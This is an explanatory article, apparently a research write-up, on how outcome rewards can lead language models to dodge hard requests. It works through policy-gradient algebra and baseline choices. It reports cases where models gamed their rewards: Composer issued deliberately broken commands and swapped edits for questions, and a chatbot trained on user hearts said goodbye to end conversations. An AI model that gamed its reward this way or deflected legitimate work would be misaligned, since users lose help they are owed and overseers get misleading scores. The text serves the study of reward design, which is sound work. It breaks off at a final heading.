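# How Outcome Rewards Can Draw Language Models Toward Easy Users and Easy Requests

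## What does it mean for a model to drift toward easy users and easy requests?

Some companies train language models on what happens after the model answers, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit, a customer stops writing, or a user comes back. Suppose an operator scores a customer-support assistant on closed tickets. One customer has forgotten a password, and the assistant can close that ticket by sending a link. Another disputes a charge on last month's bill. Resolving the dispute requires account records, a reading of the contract and perhaps a refund that the assistant has no authority to grant, so the customer may write back even after a very good answer. If training makes the assistant less likely to take on disputes, or if people with disputes give up on the service, the share of closed tickets rises even though nobody has received a better answer.

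A model drifts toward easy cases when training changes which cases it attempts or which users remain, and this change raises the measured outcome without improving the answers. A hard case is a request or user for which the current model is unlikely to get a good recorded outcome, whatever the reason. The reason may have little to do with intellectual difficulty. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) sorted programming tasks by how often a model solved them, and a much larger share of the tasks it never solved were defective. Some defective tasks had instructions of only a few words, or pointed to private discussions that the model could not open. A customer who never confirms that anything helped is also a hard case.

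### How training on outcomes works

Engineers describe the assistant as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a request. For the disputed bill, the policy might assign 60% to explaining the charge, 25% to asking for an invoice number and 15% to passing the customer to a human. The outcome reward is a training score that the operator computes from what happens after the response, for example 1 if the ticket closes and 0 if it stays open.

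Reinforcement learning connects the two. The model produces responses partly at random, and the training program looks up the reward for each one, then adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. Usually the program first subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, so that only responses that score above it become more likely. The training process doesn't specify how a ticket should be closed, so any behavior that tends to close tickets becomes more common.

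*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a worked example. Tab is a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. A policy that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when $p$ is above 0.25 and otherwise stays silent. Like silence, every other way of not attempting a request has a score, even if that score is zero or the system discards the example. Deflection means any response that avoids attempting the request: a refusal, a needless question, a handoff, a change of subject or a deliberately invalid action.

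Real outcomes are known only after a delay, and only for responses that someone saw. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which predicts the outcome from the request and the response, and use its prediction as the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that combines a model of which responses people prefer with auxiliary models that predict user behaviour from real interaction data. The system relies mainly on the preference model because the behavioural data stayed noisy after extensive filtering.

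Noise is a smaller problem than confounding, where a third factor, such as the user's skill or the request's difficulty, affects the outcome and the analyst or the reward model attributes that effect to the response. This can happen because the people who judge the answers often wrote the prompts too, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A reward model fitted to everyone's judgements together may then give jargon a high score for lay readers too. Their work concerns choices between pairs of answers, but closed tickets have the same weakness. If short replies mostly go to people with forgotten passwords, short replies will seem effective at closing tickets.

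Confounding alone doesn't make a policy avoid anyone, since the assistant cannot choose who writes in. Avoidance can arise only if some available response changes how or whether a hard ticket is counted.

### Why developers use outcomes anyway

A mathematics problem can come with an answer key, and many programming tasks come with tests, but the disputed bill has neither. The Qwen Team argue that useful work is ordinarily like this, because people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. Tests are easy to run but check only a small part of what the user meant, and expert review covers more but doesn't scale. User feedback at least comes from the people whose intentions are at stake, though it too is a proxy for those intentions.

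*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with real users rather than simulated ones because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The Decoder reports a more ambitious version of the argument from the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who think human feedback should count only where it is based on the consequences of an action.

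Most consequences of a model's responses leave little evidence. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated judge labelled users' reactions across some 125,000 sessions with coding assistants. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People whose problem is solved mostly move on without saying so, and people who have given up are silent too. An operator who wants a score for every conversation therefore has to decide how to interpret silence.

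Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has published its answer to that question. Its support agent, Fin, runs on a model that the company trained with reinforcement learning grounded in real resolution outcomes, as VentureBeat reported. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), that model handles nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations, and Fin resolves almost two million issues a week. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out what the company bills as a success. Imagine four customers with the same disputed bill, none of whom gets it settled by Fin:

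- One receives an answer, finds it useless and leaves. This counts as a resolution, unless the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.
- One receives a clarifying question and doesn't reply. The system records no resolution state.
- One reaches a human because the business set up a procedure that ends in a handoff. This counts as a successful outcome, at the same price as a resolution.
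- One asks for a human. This counts as an escalation, and Intercom doesn't charge for it.

Billing rules show how much the record of a hard case can depend on what the assistant does last, though the training score may follow different rules.

Closure can still be a useful measure. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 80.8% of a new support agent's conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for an older scripted bot. Because a closed conversation isn't necessarily a resolved one, the trial also measured the share of customers who wrote again within 48 hours, which was 28.9% for the new agent and 34.1% for the bot. Some customers may not have written again because they had given up, but expert reviewers also found errors in far fewer of the new agent's conversations (9.3% against 25.9%).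 Random assignment gave both systems a similar mix of customers, so easier customers are unlikely to explain these differences.

### Three forms of drift

The quickest form of drift is avoiding a hard request when it arrives. Training makes the model less likely to explain a disputed charge, for example, and more likely to deflect. The avoidance is visible within a single reply, and it can develop within days if a company retrains several times a day. Cursor's engineers found it in Composer, which for a time produced broken commands or asked questions to put off risky edits.

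Steering changes the scope of a conversation over several turns. For example, a customer asks why the bill is wrong, and the assistant explains how to download an invoice, then offers to set up payment reminders. The customer says thanks and the ticket closes. A count of refusals would miss this, because the assistant did answer something. A closely related problem occurs in code completion, where the tool itself chooses how much to attempt. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that focusing heavily on that number could favour large volumes of short, simple suggestions. It added measures such as how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

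The slowest form of drift is a change in who comes back. Over weeks or months, retention (the share of users who keep using a service from one period to the next) falls among people with billing disputes and holds steady among people who forget passwords. The case mix, meaning the shares of easy and hard cases among those counted, becomes easier, even if every reply looks exactly as it did before.

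Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the wider phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. They distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user is interested in. Support work suggests a case in between, where a customer keeps the account but learns to phone about bills and use the assistant only for passwords. Retention figures would show nothing wrong, even though the assistant would no longer receive that customer's billing disputes.

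### Incentives and passive selection

A model's mix of cases can become easier in two ways, and each needs a different fix. If avoiding hard cases raises the reward, training can make the model more likely to avoid them. Badly served users may also leave on their own, and their departure improves the average outcome.

An example shows how much the second process can raise the closure rate. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 tickets a month. Half are password resets, of which it closes 90%, and half are disputes, of which it closes 30%, so its overall closure rate is 60%. Now suppose half the customers with disputes leave. The assistant then receives 750 tickets a month and closes 525 of them, or 70%, even though its policy hasn't changed. Training never rewarded those customers' departure, and contributed to it only by producing the poor answers that drove them away.

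Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learning system if the system would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present even when the training process cannot respond to it.

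The support assistant illustrates the gap. If each reply earns its reward within a day, a customer's cancellation next month doesn't affect the score of the reply that caused it. Losing that customer would raise the monthly closure rate, but the training reward doesn't reflect this incentive. It can fully reflect the incentive to deflect the current dispute, because the reward for that ticket depends on how the assistant handles it. Scoring return visits could even discourage the assistant from losing customers, by counting a cancellation against the conversation before it, provided the operator keeps departed customers in the calculation.

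Krueger and colleagues make the general point that hiding or removing an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, and this applies to departing users. An operator can remove every reward for avoidance from training and still lose people with disputes, because the model still answers their questions badly. Correcting the reward addresses the incentive, but passive selection continues until the service improves for the people it is losing, and the figures will be misleading for as long as they leave those people out.

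A training update requires only that responses differ in reward, and passive selection requires only that customers can go elsewhere. The model doesn't have to intend anything or represent users as "easy" or "hard" in either process.

### When not attempting is the right response

Drift is hard to judge because declining a request, asking questions about it or handing it to someone else is sometimes correct. An assistant with no authority to grant refunds should pass a disputed bill to someone who has it, but doing the same with a forgotten password wastes everybody's time.

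Cursor's Tab may be a benign case of this drift. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the policy mostly dropped suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The developers wanted this, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit. But we can't tell from the totals whose suggestions disappeared, and a programmer working in an obscure language may now see almost none.

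The support agent of Stoianov and colleagues showed the same ambiguity, although its training rewards came from checking answers against records, not from customer outcomes. When they rewarded only factual precision, the agent adopted what they read as a more evasive strategy. It wrote answers in 77.6% of test conversations, against 81.2% when the reward also gave credit for covering the facts in a human operator's reply, and it addressed the customer's need less often. In their main comparison, however, the version that answered less often addressed the need more often. A version they had trained to imitate a stronger model wrote answers in only 60.2% of cases and addressed the need in 80.4%, while the version they deployed answered in 88.9% and addressed the need in 71.5%. The deployed version also made fewer unsupported statements.

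A change in the attempt rate, whether a fall or a rise, therefore doesn't show on its own whether a model has become better or worse. We would also need to know what would have happened if the model had attempted the cases it didn't, and outcome records seldom include this.

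## When does training reward a model for avoiding a hard case?

Some customers never confirm that anything helped, so their tickets stay open whatever the assistant writes. In the simplest case, rewarding a model for closed tickets doesn't teach it to avoid these customers. Training compares the possible responses to a request with each other, and a customer who lowers the reward of every response equally leaves that comparison unchanged.

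### Why a difficult user is harmless by default

Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a response, $R$ the outcome reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives that response, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, start from the standard formula for that direction, the policy gradient:

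$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The reward scales that change, and a negative reward reverses it.

Now suppose the outcome is response quality plus a fixed user effect, $R = q(x,y) + b(u)$, and the response cannot change who is asking. For a given request from a given user, the user effect contributes on average

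$$b(u)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(u)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(u)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so training cannot make all of them less likely at once.

Han and Hu prove this for any baseline that is independent of the response given the request. The baseline may be random and may depend on the request. A user effect meets the same condition if the model picks its response from the request alone, so the proof also applies to user effects, even those the operator can't measure.

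In the disputed bill example, the policy explains the charge 60% of the time and does something else 40% of the time, and the reward from this customer is −1 either way. In a simple policy with one adjustable preference per response, each explanation lowers the preference for explaining by 0.4 units, and each other response raises it by 0.6. These changes cancel on average, since $0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

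User effects still add noise, because they move the policy in any single update for no good reason. Jackson and colleagues found that the live training objective for Cursor's Composer was noisy and needed large batches of data to show progress. Differences between programmers are plausibly part of the cause.

The cancellation also depends on how developers weight responses in training. The responses usually come from a slightly older or differently implemented copy of the model, so developers reweight each one by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. To keep training stable, they often cap these ratios or discard extreme ones. Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward then changes the update. A user effect could change the policy in this way, but the result doesn't imply that the change would favour avoidance.

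To see what does favour avoidance, consider a policy that can only attempt a request or deflect it, and attempts it with probability $a$. Applying the same formula, the expected push towards attempting is

$$a(1-a)\,(r_{\text{attempt}} - r_{\text{deflect}})$$

where the two $r$ terms are the average rewards for attempting and deflecting that request. Training makes avoidance more likely when deflecting earns more than attempting. A user effect cancels out of the difference only if it enters both terms, and in practice a deflection often escapes it.

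### What happens when deflected cases leave the data

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people write to an assistant. Fifty have easy requests, which it resolves 80% of the time if it tries, and 50 have hard ones, which it resolves 30% of the time if it tries. It helps $40 + 15 = 55$ people if it attempts every request and 40 if it deflects all the hard ones. In the second case, its recorded success rate depends on how the operator counts the deflections.

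| What the assistant does | How the operator counts deflections | Recorded success | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | There are none | 55% | 55 |
| Deflects hard requests | Leaves them out | 80% | 40 |
| Deflects hard requests | Half the users fall silent and count as successes, the rest as failures | 65% | 40 |
| Deflects hard requests | Counts all of them as failures | 40% | 40 |

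Training updates depend on the reward for each response, not on the monthly rate, so training won't necessarily reinforce a behaviour that improves the record. It does if silence counts as success. With rewards of 1 and 0, deflecting a hard request then earns 0.5 on average and attempting it earns 0.3, so training favours deflecting whatever baseline the program subtracts. Attempting an easy request earns 0.8, so training still favours attempting those.

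If the operator leaves deflections out, the result depends on the baseline. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common choices. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward for each request. GRPO averages the rewards of several responses to the same request. REINFORCE++ averages over the whole batch, meaning all the requests used for one update, and this average "may poorly approximate each prompt's individual value". As long as the program counts every response, a poor approximation mostly adds noise, by the argument above. That argument fails once the program drops some responses, because it then subtracts the baseline only from the ones that remain.

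Suppose the batch-wide baseline is 0.55, the average when the assistant attempts everything. After subtracting the baseline, attempts at hard requests average $0.30 - 0.55 = -0.25$. A dropped deflection produces no update, which is equivalent to a score of 0 after subtraction. Since 0 is better than −0.25, the assistant learns to avoid hard requests more often.

Training then discourages each remaining hard attempt more strongly. When the assistant deflects half of the hard requests, the baseline, which is the average over the kept cases, rises to about 0.63, and a hard attempt scores −0.33. As the assistant deflects the last hard requests, the baseline approaches 0.80 and the score approaches −0.50. Under this arrangement, training discourages attempts at any request whose chance of success is below the batch average, so a request can become "hard" because other people's requests are easier.

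Either of two changes removes this push. The operator can calculate a separate baseline for each request from the kept responses. Attempts at a hard request then have an average advantage of $0.30 - 0.30 = 0$, so training favours neither attempting nor deflecting. Alternatively, the operator can keep deflections in the data and score them as 0, the same as a failure. An attempt at a hard request then earns 0.30 more on average than a deflection under any valid baseline, so training favours attempting, even where a handoff would serve the customer better.

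A per-request baseline over kept responses still leaves a loophole. If $k$ is the share of responses kept for a request and $s$ is the success rate among them, the expected update works out as

$$\nabla(ks) - s\,\nabla k = k\,\nabla s$$

so training raises success among the kept responses and is indifferent to how many it keeps. A model can exploit this by abandoning attempts that are going badly. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at hard requests, 30 of which would succeed, and breaks off 45 of them, including 10 of the 30. The recorded success rate rises from 30% to $20/55$, or 36%, while the number of people helped falls from 30 to 20.

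### Experiments with dropped responses

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1* is a family of models trained to solve problems in mathematics and code. Its developers ran a close analogue of this example with answers that ran out of space. As the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains, about 40% of the responses initially reached the length limit before giving a final answer. The developers sampled 16 responses to each problem and compared three ways of treating the unfinished ones:

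- When they left unfinished responses out of both the updates and the baseline, accuracy rose among finished responses, but overall accuracy fell and the unfinished share grew steadily. They thought this looked like "a form of reward hacking".
- When they left unfinished responses out of the updates but counted them as 0 in the baseline, the results fell in between. Finished responses then beat the baseline on average, which favours finishing, but no update makes the unfinished ones less likely directly.
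- When they scored unfinished responses as 0 and trained on them like any other failure, the unfinished share fell and overall accuracy rose. Accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply at first. The developers used this treatment in the final models.

The first treatment matches the per-request baseline over kept responses, and it failed in the way the algebra allows, although running out of space isn't the same as avoiding a problem. All three versions reached the same accuracy on a competition test when the developers gave them four times as much space, so the damage was limited.

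Other teams have had mixed results from leaving out truncated responses. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that when this was done with a software-engineering agent, reward fell steadily and then training collapsed. The developers of an earlier agent, DeepSWE, had found that it made training more stable. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to the starting models and the difficulty of the data. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the more truncated responses they left out when training coding models, the faster responses grew towards the limit. Leaving out all of them gave a quick improvement followed by a decline. Leaving out only some, chosen from those that weren't repetitive or already wrong, worked better than leaving out all or none.

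So exclusion can be a reasonable way to handle bad data, particularly when a response might have been correct if it had been allowed to run longer. Exclusion is most dangerous when the model can influence which responses the program excludes, as Composer could by deliberately issuing broken commands.

### When not trying is the safe score

Deflection can also win when the program counts every case. The 25% threshold in Cursor's simplified reward for Tab is one instance of a general rule. If a success earns $g$, a failure costs $l$ and a deflection earns 0, attempting pays only when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

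$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the threshold is 50%. Attempting the hard requests in the example gives an average reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so training favours deflecting them. With Tab's rewards, the average would be $0.75 \times 0.3 - 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.05$, so training would slightly favour attempting them.

Subtracting a baseline or adding a constant to the rewards for success, failure and deflection doesn't remove the incentive to deflect, because either change shifts the scores for attempting and deflecting by the same amount. To remove it, the operator has to change the reward for deflection relative to the other two, or change the penalty for failure.

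A neutral score also makes the user effect matter again. A programmer who rejects almost everything lowers the reward for showing a suggestion but not the reward for staying silent, so $b(u)$ appears in $r_{\text{attempt}}$ but not in $r_{\text{deflect}}$. Suppose two programmers get equally useful suggestions, and one accepts 35% of them while the other accepts 20%. Under Tab's threshold, a model that can distinguish them by their code would stop showing suggestions to the second.

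Companies can get the same result without reinforcement learning by using a filter. Jackson and colleagues describe one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It calculated a score from eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid the new suggestion if the score was below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. If so, a rejection could make Copilot less likely to show the next suggestion, even if it was good.

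Invalid actions can also spread when they carry no immediate penalty. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) trains agents to search for information. In an early version, a malformed command returned an error message and the agent carried on. After about 40 training steps, smaller models frequently collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed commands. The developers then ended such runs immediately and treated them as format violations. The collapse may have been instability rather than avoidance of hard questions, but it shows how quickly such behaviour can spread.

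### Why live training seldom compares responses to the same request

Developers can easily calculate a baseline for each request when they can ask the model the same question many times. A mathematics problem doesn't change between attempts, so GRPO can sample 16 solutions and use their average reward as the baseline. This average approximates the expected reward for the request, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives as the baseline that minimises noise. However, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that very hard requests, where nearly every response fails, get little weight in the updates.

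Simulated users make the same comparison possible for conversations. *UserRL* (2025) collects a group of complete conversations for each query and compares their scores. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to decide when an ambiguous request needs a clarifying question, and runs four complete conversations for each training episode. The simulated user starts each conversation with no memory of the earlier attempts.

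A live customer usually sees one reply and reacts to it, and the operator can't go back and try a different one. Another customer with a similar bill may have a different contract and more or less patience. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that even in simulation, two conversations almost never have identical histories when users write freely, so its method groups turns by a simplified description of the situation.

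Some methods estimate a request's own baseline from fewer samples. Gong and colleagues use one response per request during training and estimate the baseline as a weighted average of the rewards for other requests in the batch, with more weight on the informative ones. Their estimates had 69% less squared error than the batch-wide average. But the method starts with several responses to each request from the starting model, all scored by an automatic checker, and a support service has no such checker. Another option is a network that predicts the reward from the request, which doesn't need repeated responses. But it can correct for difficulty only as far as the request reveals it, and some billing problems look simple until someone opens the account.

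A reward model can also restore the comparison between replies to the same request, because it can score any number of candidate replies to an old request without involving the user again. But these scores are predictions, which can still be affected by who the user was.

### How a reward model credits the wrong thing

Suppose the assistant attempts all 100 requests and ends some replies with a cheerful line. The line appears in 30 of the 50 easy cases and 10 of the 50 hard ones, and doesn't affect any outcome. Replies with the line succeed $(24 + 3)/40 = 67.5\%$ of the time, and replies without it succeed $(16 + 12)/60 \approx 46.7\%$ of the time. A reward model that doesn't distinguish easy requests from hard ones would score the line as if it raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points.

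With enough data, a reward model that takes the request as input could compare easy cases with other easy cases, and the difference would disappear. But in practice, most requests in the records have only one response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that if two features always occur together, such as professional topics and a formal tone, no method can use the records alone to separate their effects.

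They also show that choices between two responses to the same request offer some protection. A fixed effect of the request adds the same amount to both responses' rewards, so it doesn't change the predicted choice. They think real effects are rarely this simple, because the best response often depends on the kind of request (a summary should be more concise than a story, for example). A closed ticket offers even less protection, because it reflects a single response with no other to compare it to.

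The policy gradient cannot remove a user effect that the reward model has attributed to the wording, because that effect is now a term that changes with $y$ and no longer factors out of the sum as $b(u)$ did. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes the same problem with baselines, where a baseline that depends on the sampled response biases the gradient and can lead training to a worse policy. In support work, the policy would learn to write replies that resemble those given to people with easy problems. A closing line does little harm by itself, but a reply can also resemble an easy case by ending a conversation that the user still needs.

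Something close to this happened at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a message. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, often as the user was ending a conversation on a good note. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The researchers then trained three versions of a chat model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a different weight in each version, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

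| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (reference) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the reference version. The one with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes most often when the user's message was unclear or contained no clear instruction. In one example, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. Unclear messages are hard cases in the sense used here, and saying goodbye deflects them.

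The stage of the conversation is the likely confounder, because a satisfied user who is about to leave may both prompt a farewell and give a heart. Some users may also like warm farewells, and hearts rose in a randomised test, so the trained models did appeal to people in some way. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, so it discouraged one kind of deflection while encouraging another. Which hard cases a reward model teaches a policy to avoid, and how, depends on chance patterns in the data.

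### How an early reply changes the later questions

So far the request has been fixed before the model responds. In a conversation this is true only of the first message, because each reply affects what the user asks next. The multi-step version of the gradient that Han and Hu set out averages over the situations that the policy itself reaches. The difficulty of a second question therefore cancels when the model chooses its answer to that question, but not when it chooses the first reply, which helped determine the question.

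Suppose 100 customers dispute a bill. If the assistant asks which charge is wrong, 90 continue with the dispute and 10 switch to an easy question. If it explains how to download an invoice, 30 continue and 70 switch. In both cases, the assistant then succeeds on 30% of disputes and 80% of easy questions. The average reward is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35$ for asking about the charge and $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.65$ for explaining the invoice. Training therefore favours explaining the invoice, although this settles only 9 disputes instead of 27.

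The policy gradient treats this like a useful clarifying question, because both raise the reward by making the next turn easier. They differ in whether the customer's original problem became easier or the customer gave up on it, which a reward based on the end of the conversation doesn't record.

Scoring individual turns more finely only partly helps. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, every turn in a conversation gets the same credit for the final result, so training reinforces a useful question and a redundant one equally. *Not Every User Says It All* also compares turns that start from the same situation, which better measures each turn's own contribution. But the invoice reply would still get credit for the easy question that followed it. An operator could score each reply only on what happens before the next reply. This would remove the incentive to steer, but also any reward for a question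 whose benefit comes two turns later.

### Choosing between whole models

Companies also choose between finished versions of a model, and choosing by average outcomes can favour a version that loses difficult users even if no single update favoured losing them. $b(u)$ cancels when comparing responses to the same request, but two versions that have kept different users receive different requests. Testing every version on a fixed set of requests avoids that problem. Han and colleagues did so with 10,000 requests, and across ten versions the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They recommend using the score to block bad releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because a fixed set of requests doesn't correct a reward model that gives goodbyes high scores.

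## Have deployed language models learned to dodge hard requests?

At least one has. The developers of Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, report that it twice learned to avoid work that was likely to lower its score, once by issuing broken commands and once by asking questions instead of editing code. Customer service companies count outcomes in ways that could reward avoidance, but their published results don't show whether any model has learned to avoid hard requests.

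### How Composer learns from its users

A programmer gives Composer a task in ordinary language, and the model reads files, runs terminal commands and edits the code. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle with four steps:

1. The editor records how people react to the current version, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (short chunks of text) from these sessions into rewards.
2. The training program adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
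3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards are based on the behaviour of the version in training or one very close to it. The engineers would expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

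In Cursor's live comparison of Composer 1.5 versions, response time fell by 10.3%, alongside the small improvements in lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor doesn't give the sample size, the margins of error or the share of requests on which each version made an edit. That share would be the most useful of the three, because a model that avoids risky work makes fewer edits.

### Broken commands

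Composer acts through tool calls, commands in a fixed format that the editor can carry out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which is understandable because such examples look like corrupted data. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer then "figured out" that it would never receive a negative reward if it deliberately made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail.

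Dropping responses can produce the same pattern without the plan that "figured out" suggests. Suppose that on some kind of hard task, Composer garbles a command 2% of the time. Training makes failed attempts less likely but has no direct effect on the garbled commands, because those responses are dropped, so their share grows. On easy tasks, training makes successful attempts more likely, so the share of garbled commands shrinks. After enough updates, broken commands are concentrated on the tasks that the model would probably have failed. Cursor hasn't published transcripts from these sessions, so we can't tell whether anything more deliberate happened.

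Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. The model then gains nothing by making a broken call instead of risking a failed attempt, as long as the broken call scores at least as badly. Cursor doesn't give the size of the penalty. The fix has no obvious downside, since nobody wants a broken call.

### Questions in place of edits

The second incident was harder to fix because the behaviour was sometimes right. Cursor calculated part of Composer's reward from the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, and asking a clarifying question instead avoided that penalty, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid over-eager editing. But because of what the engineers call a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses", and without intervention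 the editing rate dropped steeply.

Cursor doesn't explain the quirk. A neutral score for questions would not explain it by itself. Suppose Composer receives four equally common kinds of request, and its edits succeed 95%, 75%, 55% and 35% of the time, respectively. If a successful edit scores 1, a failed edit scores -1 and a question scores 0, an edit has a higher expected score than a question whenever its chance of success is above 50%. Training would replace edits with questions only for the hardest kind, so the editing rate would settle at 75%.

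Now suppose the program leaves questions out of the baseline and compares each edit with the average edit in the batch. That average starts at 65%, so training discourages edits on the two harder kinds of request. Once Composer stops making those edits, the average rises to 85%, and the requests with a 75% success rate fall below it. When Composer stops editing for those too, it edits only for the easiest quarter of requests. At every stage the riskiest remaining edits score below average, so the incentive to ask instead never reverses. Cursor's reward may have worked quite differently, but this arrangement would produce the collapse its engineers describe.

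The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to "stabilize this behavior", but they don't describe the change. Counting every question as a failure, as they had done with broken commands, would have discouraged useful questions too. A stable editing rate also solves only part of the problem, because the model could ask the right number of questions about the wrong requests.

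Jackson and colleagues also don't state how far the editing rate fell, though they chart it over time. They don't report how often Composer broke its commands, how long either behaviour lasted, which tasks or programming languages it affected, or whether the programmers concerned used Composer less afterwards. Their account is good evidence that both behaviours occurred, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but we can't use it to estimate how much work went undone. It also may not describe later versions, because the reinforcement learning for Composer 2.5 used a simulated environment, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

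### Do real users make avoidance harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from recording a reaction to calculating a reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that real users make reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the developers wanted) harder to get away with. When a model cheats in a simulation, its score rises and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. If the reward captures what they want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

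The definition helps only if the reward captures what users want, and in both incidents it didn't. The two cases also support rather weakly the practical claim that users will reveal the mistake. A programmer who received a broken command may well have been annoyed, but the program discarded the example, so the annoyance had no effect on training. The engineers caught the second problem by watching the editing rate, and they don't mention complaints in either case. A programmer who gets an unnecessary question will often just answer it rather than complain.

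Avoidance could have improved all three of Cursor's published measures. Suppose Composer edits the code on all of 100 requests and 70 of the edits last. It then replaces the 40 riskiest edits with questions, and 15 of those edits would have lasted. The share of edits that last rises from 70% to 92% (55 of 60), although the programmers have 15 fewer good edits, unless their answers to the questions lead to some later. Response time would probably fall too, because a question is quicker to write than an edit, and people may be less likely to complain about a question than about bad code. This doesn't show that the gains for Composer 1.5 came from avoidance. Cursor may have run the comparison after both fixes, and it may count lasting edits per request rather than per edit.

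Simulation handles the first kind of failure better than Jackson and colleagues suggest. If a simulated task ends with automatic tests, a broken command leaves the task unfinished, the tests fail, and the model loses points even if nobody notices the error. Developers can lose this protection by dropping examples, as the Skywork team found when it left out unfinished answers to mathematics problems. The protection therefore comes from scoring every task, which a live service can also do.

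Real users provide information that no test contains. People who find the tool useless eventually complain or leave, and an engineer who studies their sessions may find faults that nobody thought to test for. But someone has to study those sessions soon, because Cursor could release a new version every five hours. If a disappointed programmer takes a week to decide to cancel, more than thirty versions could ship in that time.

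Longer tasks might make the argument stronger. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor expects future models to work for hours before the user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", as its engineers put it, because the user would be judging a finished job. A programmer who comes back after three hours to find a question instead of code would probably object.

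### When Cursor wanted silence

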